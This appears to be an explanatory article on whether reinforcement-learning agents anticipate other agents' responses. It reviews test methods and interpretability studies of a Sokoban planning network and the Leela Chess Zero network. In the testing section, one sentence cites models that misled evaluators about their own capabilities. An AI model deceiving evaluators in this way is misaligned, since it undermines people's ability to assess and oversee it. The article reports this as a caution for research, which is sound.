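# Do agents trained by reinforcement learning anticipate how others will respond?

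## What it means to anticipate another agent's response

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays chess, sets prices or steers a robot, adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The agent tries actions without being shown the right ones, and those that earn more reward become more frequent. Often the reward also depends on how other agents respond. For example, a price cut earns money only if the competitor doesn't match it. Agents trained this way can act as though they had foreseen the response. Some may compute a prediction, while others may just repeat moves that earned reward because of how others happened to respond in the past. The two kinds of agent can look the same from the outside as long as the other agents behave as they did in training, but they act differently when another agent changes its behaviour.

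### Reinforcement learning in brief

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop between an agent and an environment. The agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy, written $\pi$, maps what it has observed to its next action. In most current systems, the policy is a neural network. If an observation contains everything relevant about the situation, it counts as the state, $s$.

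Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs an exchange rate between now and later. That is the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1: a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

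$Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, estimates the best achievable $Q$ from experience. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $s'$, it updates one stored number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

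The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the highest stored estimate for the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update closes. If the episode ends at $s'$, the $\gamma$ term is zero. The agent usually takes the action with the highest $Q$, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

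Murphy works through a three-cell corridor with a reward of 1 at the far exit, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$. In the first episode, only the step out of the last cell acquires a value, which is 1. The middle cell gets a value of 0.9 in the second episode, and the first cell gets 0.81 in the third. From then on, an agent in the first cell heads straight for a reward three steps away. It chooses each step only by comparing stored numbers, although its behaviour looks like foresight. The looking ahead happened during training, as the reward's value spread back one cell per episode.

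Policy gradient methods do without the table. They adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return $J$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

In practice the agent tries actions, and the update makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than usual and less likely if it led to less. A second network, the critic, often learns the value function to estimate the usual reward.

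Both methods are model-free, meaning the agent is neither given nor taught an explicit simulator of what follows its actions. Model-based methods have such a simulator, called a model, which is either given or learned. In practice, a model lets the agent predict the consequences of an action before taking it (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017, *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*). An agent does explicit planning, or search, when it uses its model to simulate possible continuations, including others' replies, and chooses its action based on the results.

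These labels describe how engineers built and trained the agent, not what it learned. A large enough network might learn something that works like a simulator even if nobody designed it to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that one puzzle-solving network did this.

### Other agents as part of the environment

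Ordinary reinforcement learning has no special place for a second agent. In what the field calls independent learning, each agent treats all the others as part of its surroundings and runs a single-agent algorithm. Murphy writes the environment that agent $i$ then faces as

$$\mathcal{T}_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions. The formula folds the other agents' policies $\pi_j$ into the odds of what happens next, in the same way as dice or friction.

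Hernandez-Leal and colleagues note that single-agent algorithms are sufficient while the other agents' policies stay fixed. The learner is looking for a best response, a policy that earns the most against those fixed policies. If every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone, and the set of policies is a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Neither definition requires prediction, since an agent can arrive at a best response either by working out what its rival would do or by trial and error.

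When the other agents also learn, $\pi_j$ changes, and $\mathcal{T}_i$ changes with it, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that agent $i$'s expected reward can change while its own policy is frozen, because another agent has updated. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the opponent cooperates at random in a quarter of the rounds. The best policy is to always defect, and a learner will find it. If the opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move, it will respond to constant defection by always defecting too, and the learned policy will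 no longer be the best one.

How much this matters in practice is less clear than the theory suggests. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners may fail to converge except in special settings, but often perform acceptably anyway. According to the section *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent in a turn-taking game with no hidden information can treat its opponent as part of the environment, whether the opponent already plays optimally or is still learning to, because each position has one equilibrium value to learn. The same section warns that an opponent can play badly on purpose so that the agent learns a poor strategy, then change its own play to exploit that strategy.

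In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and Wołczyk (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that, because others learn, agents need to predict and to take into account that others are predicting them. This argument is about what a good agent would need, and whether trained agents have acquired it is an empirical question. The word "anticipate" makes that question harder to answer because people use it for at least four different abilities.

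### Four abilities under one word

The least demanding form of anticipation is a learned habit. Others' past responses have shaped the agent's behaviour, but the agent does not predict their responses when it acts. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the human example of a person who pulls out a phone whenever standing in line because doing so has often been enjoyable before. Psychologists disagree about whether stored values, learned from how rewarding an action has been, explain human habits, but a Q-learner has only such values to guide its actions.

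An agent may also have an opponent model (or partner model, if the two cooperate), which represents another agent's traits, such as its goals, its skill or what it tends to do. Lin and colleagues write this model as a function $m$ that turns the history of play $h_t$ into an estimate of the others' policies, $\hat{\pi}^{-i} = m(h_t)$. Engineers can build such a function in, or a network can develop one without being designed to. An agent can have an opponent model without thinking ahead. For example, it can represent the car in front as cautious and use that only as a cue for a habit, much as it would use a red light.

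Response anticipation asks for more. The agent predicts what another agent would do after a candidate move and uses that prediction to choose the move. So the prediction has to vary with the move under consideration, and the choice has to depend on the prediction. Game theory has a pure case in the Stackelberg game, where a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before replying. Murphy describes the standard solution, backward induction: for every move the leader could make, find the follower's best reply, then pick the move whose reply leaves the leader best off. In symbols,

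$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; U_{\text{leader}}\big(a, \text{BR}_{\text{follower}}(a)\big)$$

Finally, an agent may predict how another will change its strategy during play or training. It can use such predictions for opponent shaping, which means choosing its behaviour to influence how the other agent learns or adapts.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort algorithms on a related scale, from those that ignore changes in other agents, through those that forget old data or learn opponent models, to "theory of mind" methods that model an opponent who is modelling them. Their categories describe how an algorithm is designed, so they needn't match the four abilities, which describe the trained agent. A simple algorithm trained with varied enough partners could in principle produce a sophisticated agent.

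These abilities are easy to confuse, as a recent racing system shows. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a section on "emergent anticipatory behaviors" in vehicles that learned by racing one another. For evidence, the researchers examined the critic's values at moments from a real overtaking manoeuvre, moving the learner's position around the map while holding the rivals' positions and all speeds fixed. The critic gave low values to positions near a rival and to positions ahead of the rival along its projected path. The researchers interpreted this as learned reasoning about future collisions.

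The map shows that the value depends on where a rival is heading. But a habit would produce the same pattern, because positions in front of a moving rival led to crashes and lost reward in training, and the critic averaged over those outcomes. The sweep doesn't test whether the rival would brake, swerve or block in response to a particular move. The same low-value patches would appear if the rivals followed fixed paths whatever the agent did. Because the critic is a network used in training, a map of its values is also only indirect evidence about the policy that does the driving.

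### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leader chooses A or B, and a follower then responds. B always earns the leader a reward of 3. A earns 5 if the follower is generous and 0 if it is hostile. The follower is generous throughout a long training period, so the leader's estimates settle at 5 for A and 3 for B. Then the leader can see that the follower's incentives have changed, for example because a posted rule now rewards the follower for hostility.

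A leader that predicts replies foresees that, under the new incentives, A will lead to a hostile reply and a payoff of 0, while B will give it 3. It therefore picks B in the first round after the change, before it has received a hostile reply.

A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has to be hurt first. The game ends after one exchange, so there is no next state and each hostile reply simply multiplies the estimate for A by 0.9:

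$$5 \;\to\; 4.5 \;\to\; 4.05 \;\to\; 3.65 \;\to\; 3.28 \;\to\; 2.95$$

If we ignore exploratory moves, A's estimated value drops below B's only after the fifth hostile reply, when it reaches $5 \times 0.9^5 \approx 2.95$. By then the leader has collected nothing in five rounds, while B would have yielded 15 in total. The manipulative opponent in the textbook's warning exploits this kind of lag.

An agent's choice in the first round is informative about its foresight because no hostile reply has arrived yet. The speed with which it later switches away from A does not measure foresight, since that speed varies with the learning rate even among agents that predict nothing. The same Q-learner, which makes no predictions, abandons A after one hostile reply with a learning rate of 0.5, after 51 with a rate of 0.01, and never with learning switched off.

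Even a first-round switch may not show prediction. Suppose training had included both sets of incentives, and the posted rule was part of what the Q-learner observed. It would store two values for A, 5 under the old rule and 0 under the new one, and would switch at once by looking up the right entry. A first-round switch is evidence of prediction only if training supplied no ready answer for the change. This is hard to guarantee with neural networks, because they generalise from similar cases.

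An agent can also fall between fixed habit and anticipation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, which take in the history of play so far, against a varied population of other players. The agents learned to adapt to each one within a single episode. In the leader's position, such an agent might stop choosing A after one or two hostile replies, even with its weights frozen. The agent evidently picks up something about the other player, so this is more than a fixed habit, but it need not involve predicting what the follower would do after A as opposed to B.

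An agent can also fail the test even though it predicts, if its information is out of date. A leader that simulates the follower's reply using a model from the generous period will foresee generosity and keep choosing A. Representing the follower's traits doesn't guarantee a better result, because a network could register that the follower is now hostile without having learned to use that fact in its choice. An agent that can predict changes of strategy might move to B before the follower turned, if it had noticed, for instance, that the follower was losing more each round by being generous.

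### Kinds of test

Researchers can't read a large neural network the way they can read a table of five numbers, so they use experiments to infer whether an agent anticipates others' responses. Six kinds of experiment are common, each with different weaknesses.

The most direct test is to change the other agent. In a partner-swap test, the experimenter switches off learning and pairs a trained agent with one it has never met, to see how well its existing policy works. Economists have done this with pricing algorithms. A collapse in performance shows that the policy was fitted to its old partners. Murphy gives a theoretical reason to expect collapses. An equilibrium of a sequential game doesn't specify what to do after histories that equilibrium play never reaches, so two agents can play perfectly together and still have no sensible response to a stranger. Success is harder to interpret. In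 *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) examined a choice task that psychologists had widely adopted to tell model-based from model-free behaviour. In simulations, they found that model-free strategies could under certain conditions "masquerade as being model-based", and that innocuous-looking changes to the task contributed to the problem. Since even a task designed to distinguish the two can fail to do so, a good score against a new opponent should be read with some caution.

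Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, such as whether the follower is about to turn hostile. If the probe succeeds on cases it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information. This may not reflect anything the network learned, so researchers often train the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison. The network may also never use the information. And a probe that detects a trait ("this follower is hostile") is no evidence that the network predicts a reply ("this follower will be hostile if the leader plays A").

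Causal interventions test whether the network uses the information. The experimenter changes the internal activity and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. If overwriting "generous" with "hostile" makes the leader switch from A to B, the representation influences the choice. Hieu Minh Nguyen reviews similar work on language models in a survey that opens *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Studies there used linear probes to extract what characters in a story believe, and pushing the models' activity along the same directions significantly changed their performance on questions about false beliefs. This is better evidence than a probe alone, but a forceful edit can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself, and the changed behaviour may then be poor evidence of how the network normally works. Nor does such an intervention show whether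 the representation is a forecast of a reply or a label that triggers a habit. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to alter the predicted reply to one candidate move and leave the others unchanged.

An easier check is to give an agent extra thinking time, since some networks can run additional internal steps before they act. The extra steps might help an agent that works through continuations find a better move, but they should not help one that only looks up stored values. Bush and colleagues found that their puzzle-solving agent began to benefit from extra time at about the same stage of training as its internal plans appeared, and they combined this check with probes and interventions. By itself, a gain from extra time shows only that the agent had not finished some useful computation, which could be predicting the opponent's response or processing the current board position.

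In small games researchers can calculate the exact best response and measure how far the agent falls short. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the usual yardstick is exploitability:

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{u_1^*(\pi_2) + u_2^*(\pi_1)}{2}$$

Here $u_1^*(\pi_2)$ is the most that player 1 could earn against player 2's policy, and $u_2^*(\pi_1)$ is the most that player 2 could earn against player 1's. The formula measures how much, on average, perfectly adapted opponents could take from the two policies. A score of zero means the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures how good a policy is, but does not show how the agent produces it. Choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal chance by rolling a die has an exploitability of zero, although it involves no prediction. Similarly, in the leader's game, A was the exact best response throughout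 training for both the habitual leader and the predicting one. Exploitability is hard to calculate in larger games, so researchers often train a new opponent to approximate it.

Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and this text can be read for signs of anticipation without a probe. A sentence such as "if I choose A, the follower will retaliate" has the form of response anticipation, but it might only rationalise a choice the network would have made anyway. Nguyen's survey gives another reason for caution, citing cases of models that misled evaluators about their own capabilities. Researchers can test whether the text affects the choice by replacing "retaliate" with "cooperate" and checking whether the move changes. The absence of such a sentence proves little, since a model may predict the other agent's reply without writing it down.

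## Sokoban: an agent that learned to plan from reward alone

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle, so it can't show whether an agent anticipates how others will respond. But studies of Sokoban agents have provided some of the most detailed evidence that a model-free agent can do more than look up stored values.

The player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. Walking into a box moves it one square, provided the square behind it is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may become unsolvable many moves before it ends. In the standard training levels, an 8-by-8 grid holds four boxes and four targets. Finishing a level earns 10 points, pushing a box onto a target earns 1, taking one off loses 1, and every step carries a small penalty. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, but it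 can prevent the player from finishing the level if that box then blocks the only way to the other targets.

Memorising moves doesn't help much either. The usual training set has 900,000 generated levels, and researchers test on levels the agent has never seen.

### A network without a simulator

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network that most later work has studied, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its memory has the same layout as the board, with each layer keeping a list of numbers for every square. The layers update these numbers using the current image, the numbers at neighbouring squares and the output of other layers. In the most-studied version, three layers each run three times before every move, in rounds called ticks, and the memory carries over to the next move. The network has no simulator of the puzzle and no search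 procedure, and it learns by a policy gradient method with a critic.

After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of the test levels. I2A, an agent with a built-in simulator, solved 84% in the same comparison. But a large conventional image-processing network reached 96%, so a high score by itself is weak evidence of planning.

Guez and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that a planner should show, such as doing better with extra time. They forced the agent to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which let the network keep computing on the same board. The DRC then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory didn't improve. After training on levels with four boxes, the DRC lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven.

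Since a large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, later researchers looked inside the network.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on 250 million moves. To count as a planner, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The researchers tested these conditions in turn by probing for the ingredients of a plan, tracing how the plan developed, and intervening on it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

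The researchers first had to guess what a plan would consist of, and they chose two facts about each square. One is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The other is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way the next box will go. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers could determine these values only after watching the agent play the level to the end.

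They then trained linear probes to predict these answers from the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square in question. Since the agent never visits most squares, a probe could score high accuracy by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues avoided this by using the macro F1 score. For each of the five answers, they computed

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that were correct and $R$ is the share of true cases it found. The macro score is the average over the five answers, and 1 is perfect.

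The probes scored between 0.80 and 0.86 for the agent's movements, depending on the layer, and between 0.87 and 0.93 for box pushes. Probes that received only the visible contents of the square scored 0.23 and 0.25.

That baseline is easy to beat, because you can hardly predict whether a box will cross a square from knowing only that it is empty floor. With a 3-by-3 patch of the board as input, the baseline's scores roughly double, to 0.46 and 0.52. The probes on the network gain less than 0.1 from the larger patch, so the network seems to store most of its information about a square at that square. A large gap remains between the two sets of probes. The other two parts of the procedure still matter, because the network has processed the whole board, while the baseline receives at most a 3-by-3 patch.

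### Watching it change

Decoding every square at every tick shows routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet, with several routes growing at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard technique that explores from the start and the goal simultaneously. This method suits Sokoban because both ends of a box's route are visible from the outset.

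The routes also change before the agent has acted on them. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to a nearby target, which would have sealed off another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network initially routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted one. When the researchers added a wall partway through a level, the route changed to go around it. The route changed less reliably when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, staying the same in two of the five published examples. These are hand-built levels chosen to make the process visible, so they show that the network can revise its routes but not how often it does.

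Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 levels, the decoded plans became steadily more accurate predictions of the agent's later actions over those ticks.

They also built levels to test whether harder problems need more time. The agent starts beside a box, with a target in the mouth of a corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a quick point but makes the level unsolvable. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To reach that rate, it needed two waiting steps at ten squares and three at fourteen. This is expected if the network has to extend a route back from the far end before it can detect the conflict. The result is better evidence of planning than the overall gain from thinking time, although any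 computation that passes information from square to square would presumably take longer in a longer corridor.

### Changing the route

For the third part, Bush and colleagues edited the memory directly. If $g_{x,y}$ is the list of numbers stored for a square and $w_k$ is the direction the probe associates with answer $k$, the edit is

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random directions of similar size.

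| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random direction | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random direction | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, about 30% of the time in five of the six cases. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across random directions was more than 30 percentage points, so some must have diverted the agent quite often. The trained directions did better in all six cases, though only modestly for boxes in the first layer.

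A follow-up experiment seems more telling. In another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without waiting time and the vast majority with it. Bush and colleagues then withheld the waiting time and edited the agent's memory only at the square at the corridor's mouth, to indicate that the agent would later walk through it, without adding anything about the box. This edit was highly successful in the second layer, where it led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve levels it would otherwise have failed. A label that triggers one fixed habit would not obviously have this effect, because the edit concerned a later part of the agent's walk but changed an earlier push.

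Hand-built levels are an easy test, however. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and intervened at about 24,000 points in levels from the hardest standard set. Their box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Edits made with the probe redirected the box as intended 49.3% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, excluding pushes that would obviously jam the box. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count. Once the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

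### Pacing up and down

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Every step reduces the agent's reward, so training should have removed this behavior. Their explanation is that the agent uses the extra steps to get more time to compute.

Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most damage. The decoded plans are worse than usual when a circle starts (an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments) and improve faster while it lasts. If the researchers force the agent to wait six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappear. They also trained new agents that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, and these agents replaced much of their circling with standing still.

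The same six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, close to what Guez and colleagues had found. Without the extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early in the levels that it solved only by waiting. So the agent learned to stall from reward, and stalling helps by giving it time to form a plan.

### How the network computes its plan

Probes show where a plan is but not what produces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) looks for the cause in the weights of the 2024 network. The DRC has 96 channels, 32 per layer, and each is a board-sized grid of numbers. Of these, 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, high activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

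To test this interpretation, the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting them recompute from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the larger number of plan channels.

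The plan starts as small patches of activity next to boxes and targets. Grids of weights, which the paper calls plan extension kernels, then copy activity from each square to the next in the direction of the push. Some extend the plan forward from the boxes and others extend it backward from the targets. Weaker kernels handle turns, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same kernels carry back along the route until that part fades and an alternative can replace it. When there are two routes for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

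Shifting activity one square to the right mirrors what happens to a box when the agent pushes it right. In that sense the network has learned part of a simulator without being given one. The researchers' account was precise enough that they could use it to get a network trained on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls) to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4. They found the main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

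Whether this amounts to search is less settled. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They reported, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this, because they couldn't find a stored value for each plan. The 2025 analysis found competing routes and a mechanism that selects among them. But the strength of a route's activity doesn't vary with its length, even though longer routes earn less reward. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

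Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless treat the activity as a kind of value function and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. That label seems stronger than the evidence requires. They have shown that the network builds routes, drops the ones that run into obstacles and acts on the rest, which is enough to meet the three conditions Bush and colleagues set.

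### No one else on the board

Reward may not be the only reason the DRC learned to plan, because its memory matches the board square for square. A recurrent network with a flat memory solved only 74% of the test levels in the comparison by Guez and colleagues. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in one other type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

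The larger limit is that a box has no policy. It moves the same way every time, on every square, and everything that determines its movement is visible. The extension kernels depend on this regularity, which lets one small set of weights work across the whole board. Another agent's response may depend on goals that aren't visible on the board, and it can change while the rules stay the same. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player, but the ghosts are programmed and don't learn.

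The arrows in the DRC's memory are therefore predictions about the agent's own future moves and their effects. A network could learn to make those without learning to predict another agent's choices. Researchers have also found signs of look-ahead in a chess network called Leela Chess Zero. Chess is a harder case because the opponent makes every second move.

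## Chess: a network that represents moves not yet played

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. It combines the network with a tree search that tries out moves before choosing one. Researchers interested in learned look-ahead have studied the network without the search, because any look-ahead must then happen inside the network.

Used this way, the network processes a position once, and its policy head gives every legal move a probability. Its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a bot playing only from the policy head has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess, an online chess site. That is far stronger than most amateurs but weaker than the best human players.

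The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words. Each square has its own list of 768 numbers, which fifteen layers update in turn. Every layer contains 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The network scores a move using only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Because each list of numbers belongs to a particular square, researchers know where to look for a plan, as in the Sokoban network.

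### Lessons from a search

Leela's training differs from the Sokoban agent's in an important way. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the procedure in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Leela plays games against itself, and before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the search works its way down the tree by choosing, at each position, the move $a$ with the highest value of

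$$v_a + c\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $v_a$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far, and $p_a$ is the move's probability from the policy head. The search has visited the move $n_a$ times, out of $n$ visits to all the moves available from the same position. The second term favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely visited, and $c$ sets the term's weight. When the search reaches a new position, the value head evaluates it. The search then passes the result back up the tree, flipping its sign at every turn because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

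This is explicit planning, and it includes the opponent's replies. The search chooses those replies with the same formula and network it uses for the player's own moves, so the simulated opponent is a copy of Leela.

The policy head then learns to reproduce the outcome. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{n} \log p_a$$

If 800 of 860 visits went to one move, the policy head should give that move a probability of about 0.93. The value head learns from the result of the game. Jenner and colleagues report that the network they studied learned entirely from search results produced by an earlier network.

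Leela's network learned to imitate the choices of a search that looked ahead, so it is not an example of an agent that learned to look ahead from reward alone. But the policy's training target contains only the visit counts for the first move, not the continuations that led the search to favor that move. If the network represents later moves, it probably learned to do so because this helped it match the search's choice.

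### A knight sacrifice

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their methods with a puzzle that White can win in only one way. White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only response is to capture it with a pawn. On the third move, counting both players' turns, White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The network receives only the starting position. Jenner and colleagues wanted to find out whether it already represents the rook move, and whether its preference for the knight move depends on that representation.

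They first used activation patching, a causal intervention that copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. They corrupted the puzzle with a small change to the board, here on h6. The change had to spoil the winning move for Leela while barely affecting how a much weaker network rated the moves. Such a change is more likely to matter because of its consequences several moves later than because of something obvious on the board.

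The researchers ran the network on both boards. They then reran it on the original board, replacing the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If this made the knight move less likely, the original numbers contained information that the network needed. They measured the effect as a drop in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move, and repeated the procedure for every square in every layer.

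In the early layers, patching has the largest effect at h6, the only square where the two boards differ. In the last layers, the largest effect is at g6, where the network reads off the score for the knight move. In the middle layers, it is at h4. The knight move neither starts nor ends there, but the rook will land there two moves later.

The same pattern appears across the full set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the first move's landing square, lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

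The second line of evidence concerns how this information gets from h4 to g6. One attention head, L12H12, often links the landing squares of the third and first moves. Each head has a 64-by-64 table of weights that determine how much each square draws on every other. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting the single weight for this link to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the link made less difference.

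Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Their weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece, so a "rook head" connects squares that a rook could travel between. In puzzles with more than three moves, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of the square where it lands. They left the link to the square it moves from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

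Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move. It receives the landing square of the first move, $t_1$, and estimates how likely each square $y$ is to be the landing square of the third:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The $h$ terms are the network's activations for the two squares, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe found the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. So the network contains information about the player's own next-but-one move, and the patching results indicate that it uses this information.

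### The opponent's reply

Between the two White moves comes the one that matters most for this topic, Black's capture. Here Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect.

In the knight puzzle, the paper's method can't isolate the reply, because the pawn captures on g6, where the knight has just landed. The first two moves share a landing square in 83% of the puzzles studied, compared with 47% before the collection was filtered. In the remaining puzzles, patching the reply's landing square had no effect that stood out. Cutting the link in L12H12 from the third move's square to the reply's square had even less effect than cutting the link to the first move's square.

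Jenner and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The reply may be so obvious in these puzzles that the network needs little computation to find it. Or the test may be unsuited to detecting that computation, because hiding the opponent's best defence doesn't make the player's first move look worse and might even make it look better. The correct move's log odds would then not be expected to drop, even in a network that relied on predicting the reply.

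*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the same network using puzzles sorted by which moves share a landing square. In puzzles where the first five moves all land on different squares, probes identified the opponent's moves with high accuracy. But probes on a random network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so some of the accuracy for the first reply may come from regularities in chess positions. Patching showed no significant direct effect for an opponent's move in any group where that move had its own landing square. The network therefore appears to encode the opponent's replies, but these results don't show that it uses them.

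There is some indirect evidence that the network anticipates the opponent's reply. Moving the rook to h4 immediately doesn't win, so a network that represents it as the third move must allow for the capture in between. It might predict the capture, or it might have learned the sacrifice and checkmate as a single pattern, without representing the capture separately. Researchers could test this by altering the represented reply and checking whether the network changes its first move. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

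The choice of puzzles further limits how widely the result applies. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed any in which the weak network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They kept only those in which Leela gave each of these moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. Without the requirement on the reply, the third move would depend on which reply the opponent chose, and no probe could predict that move well. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

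These filters make sense for detecting look-ahead, and the researchers say that Leela may not look ahead in every position. But the last filter removes many of the positions in which an opponent has a real choice, where anticipating a response would be hardest. The results also depend partly on the sacrifices. When the first two moves land on different squares, most of the effects are weaker, and the comparison for L12H12 reverses, so that removing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than removing the one that links the third move to the first.

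### Longer lines and alternatives

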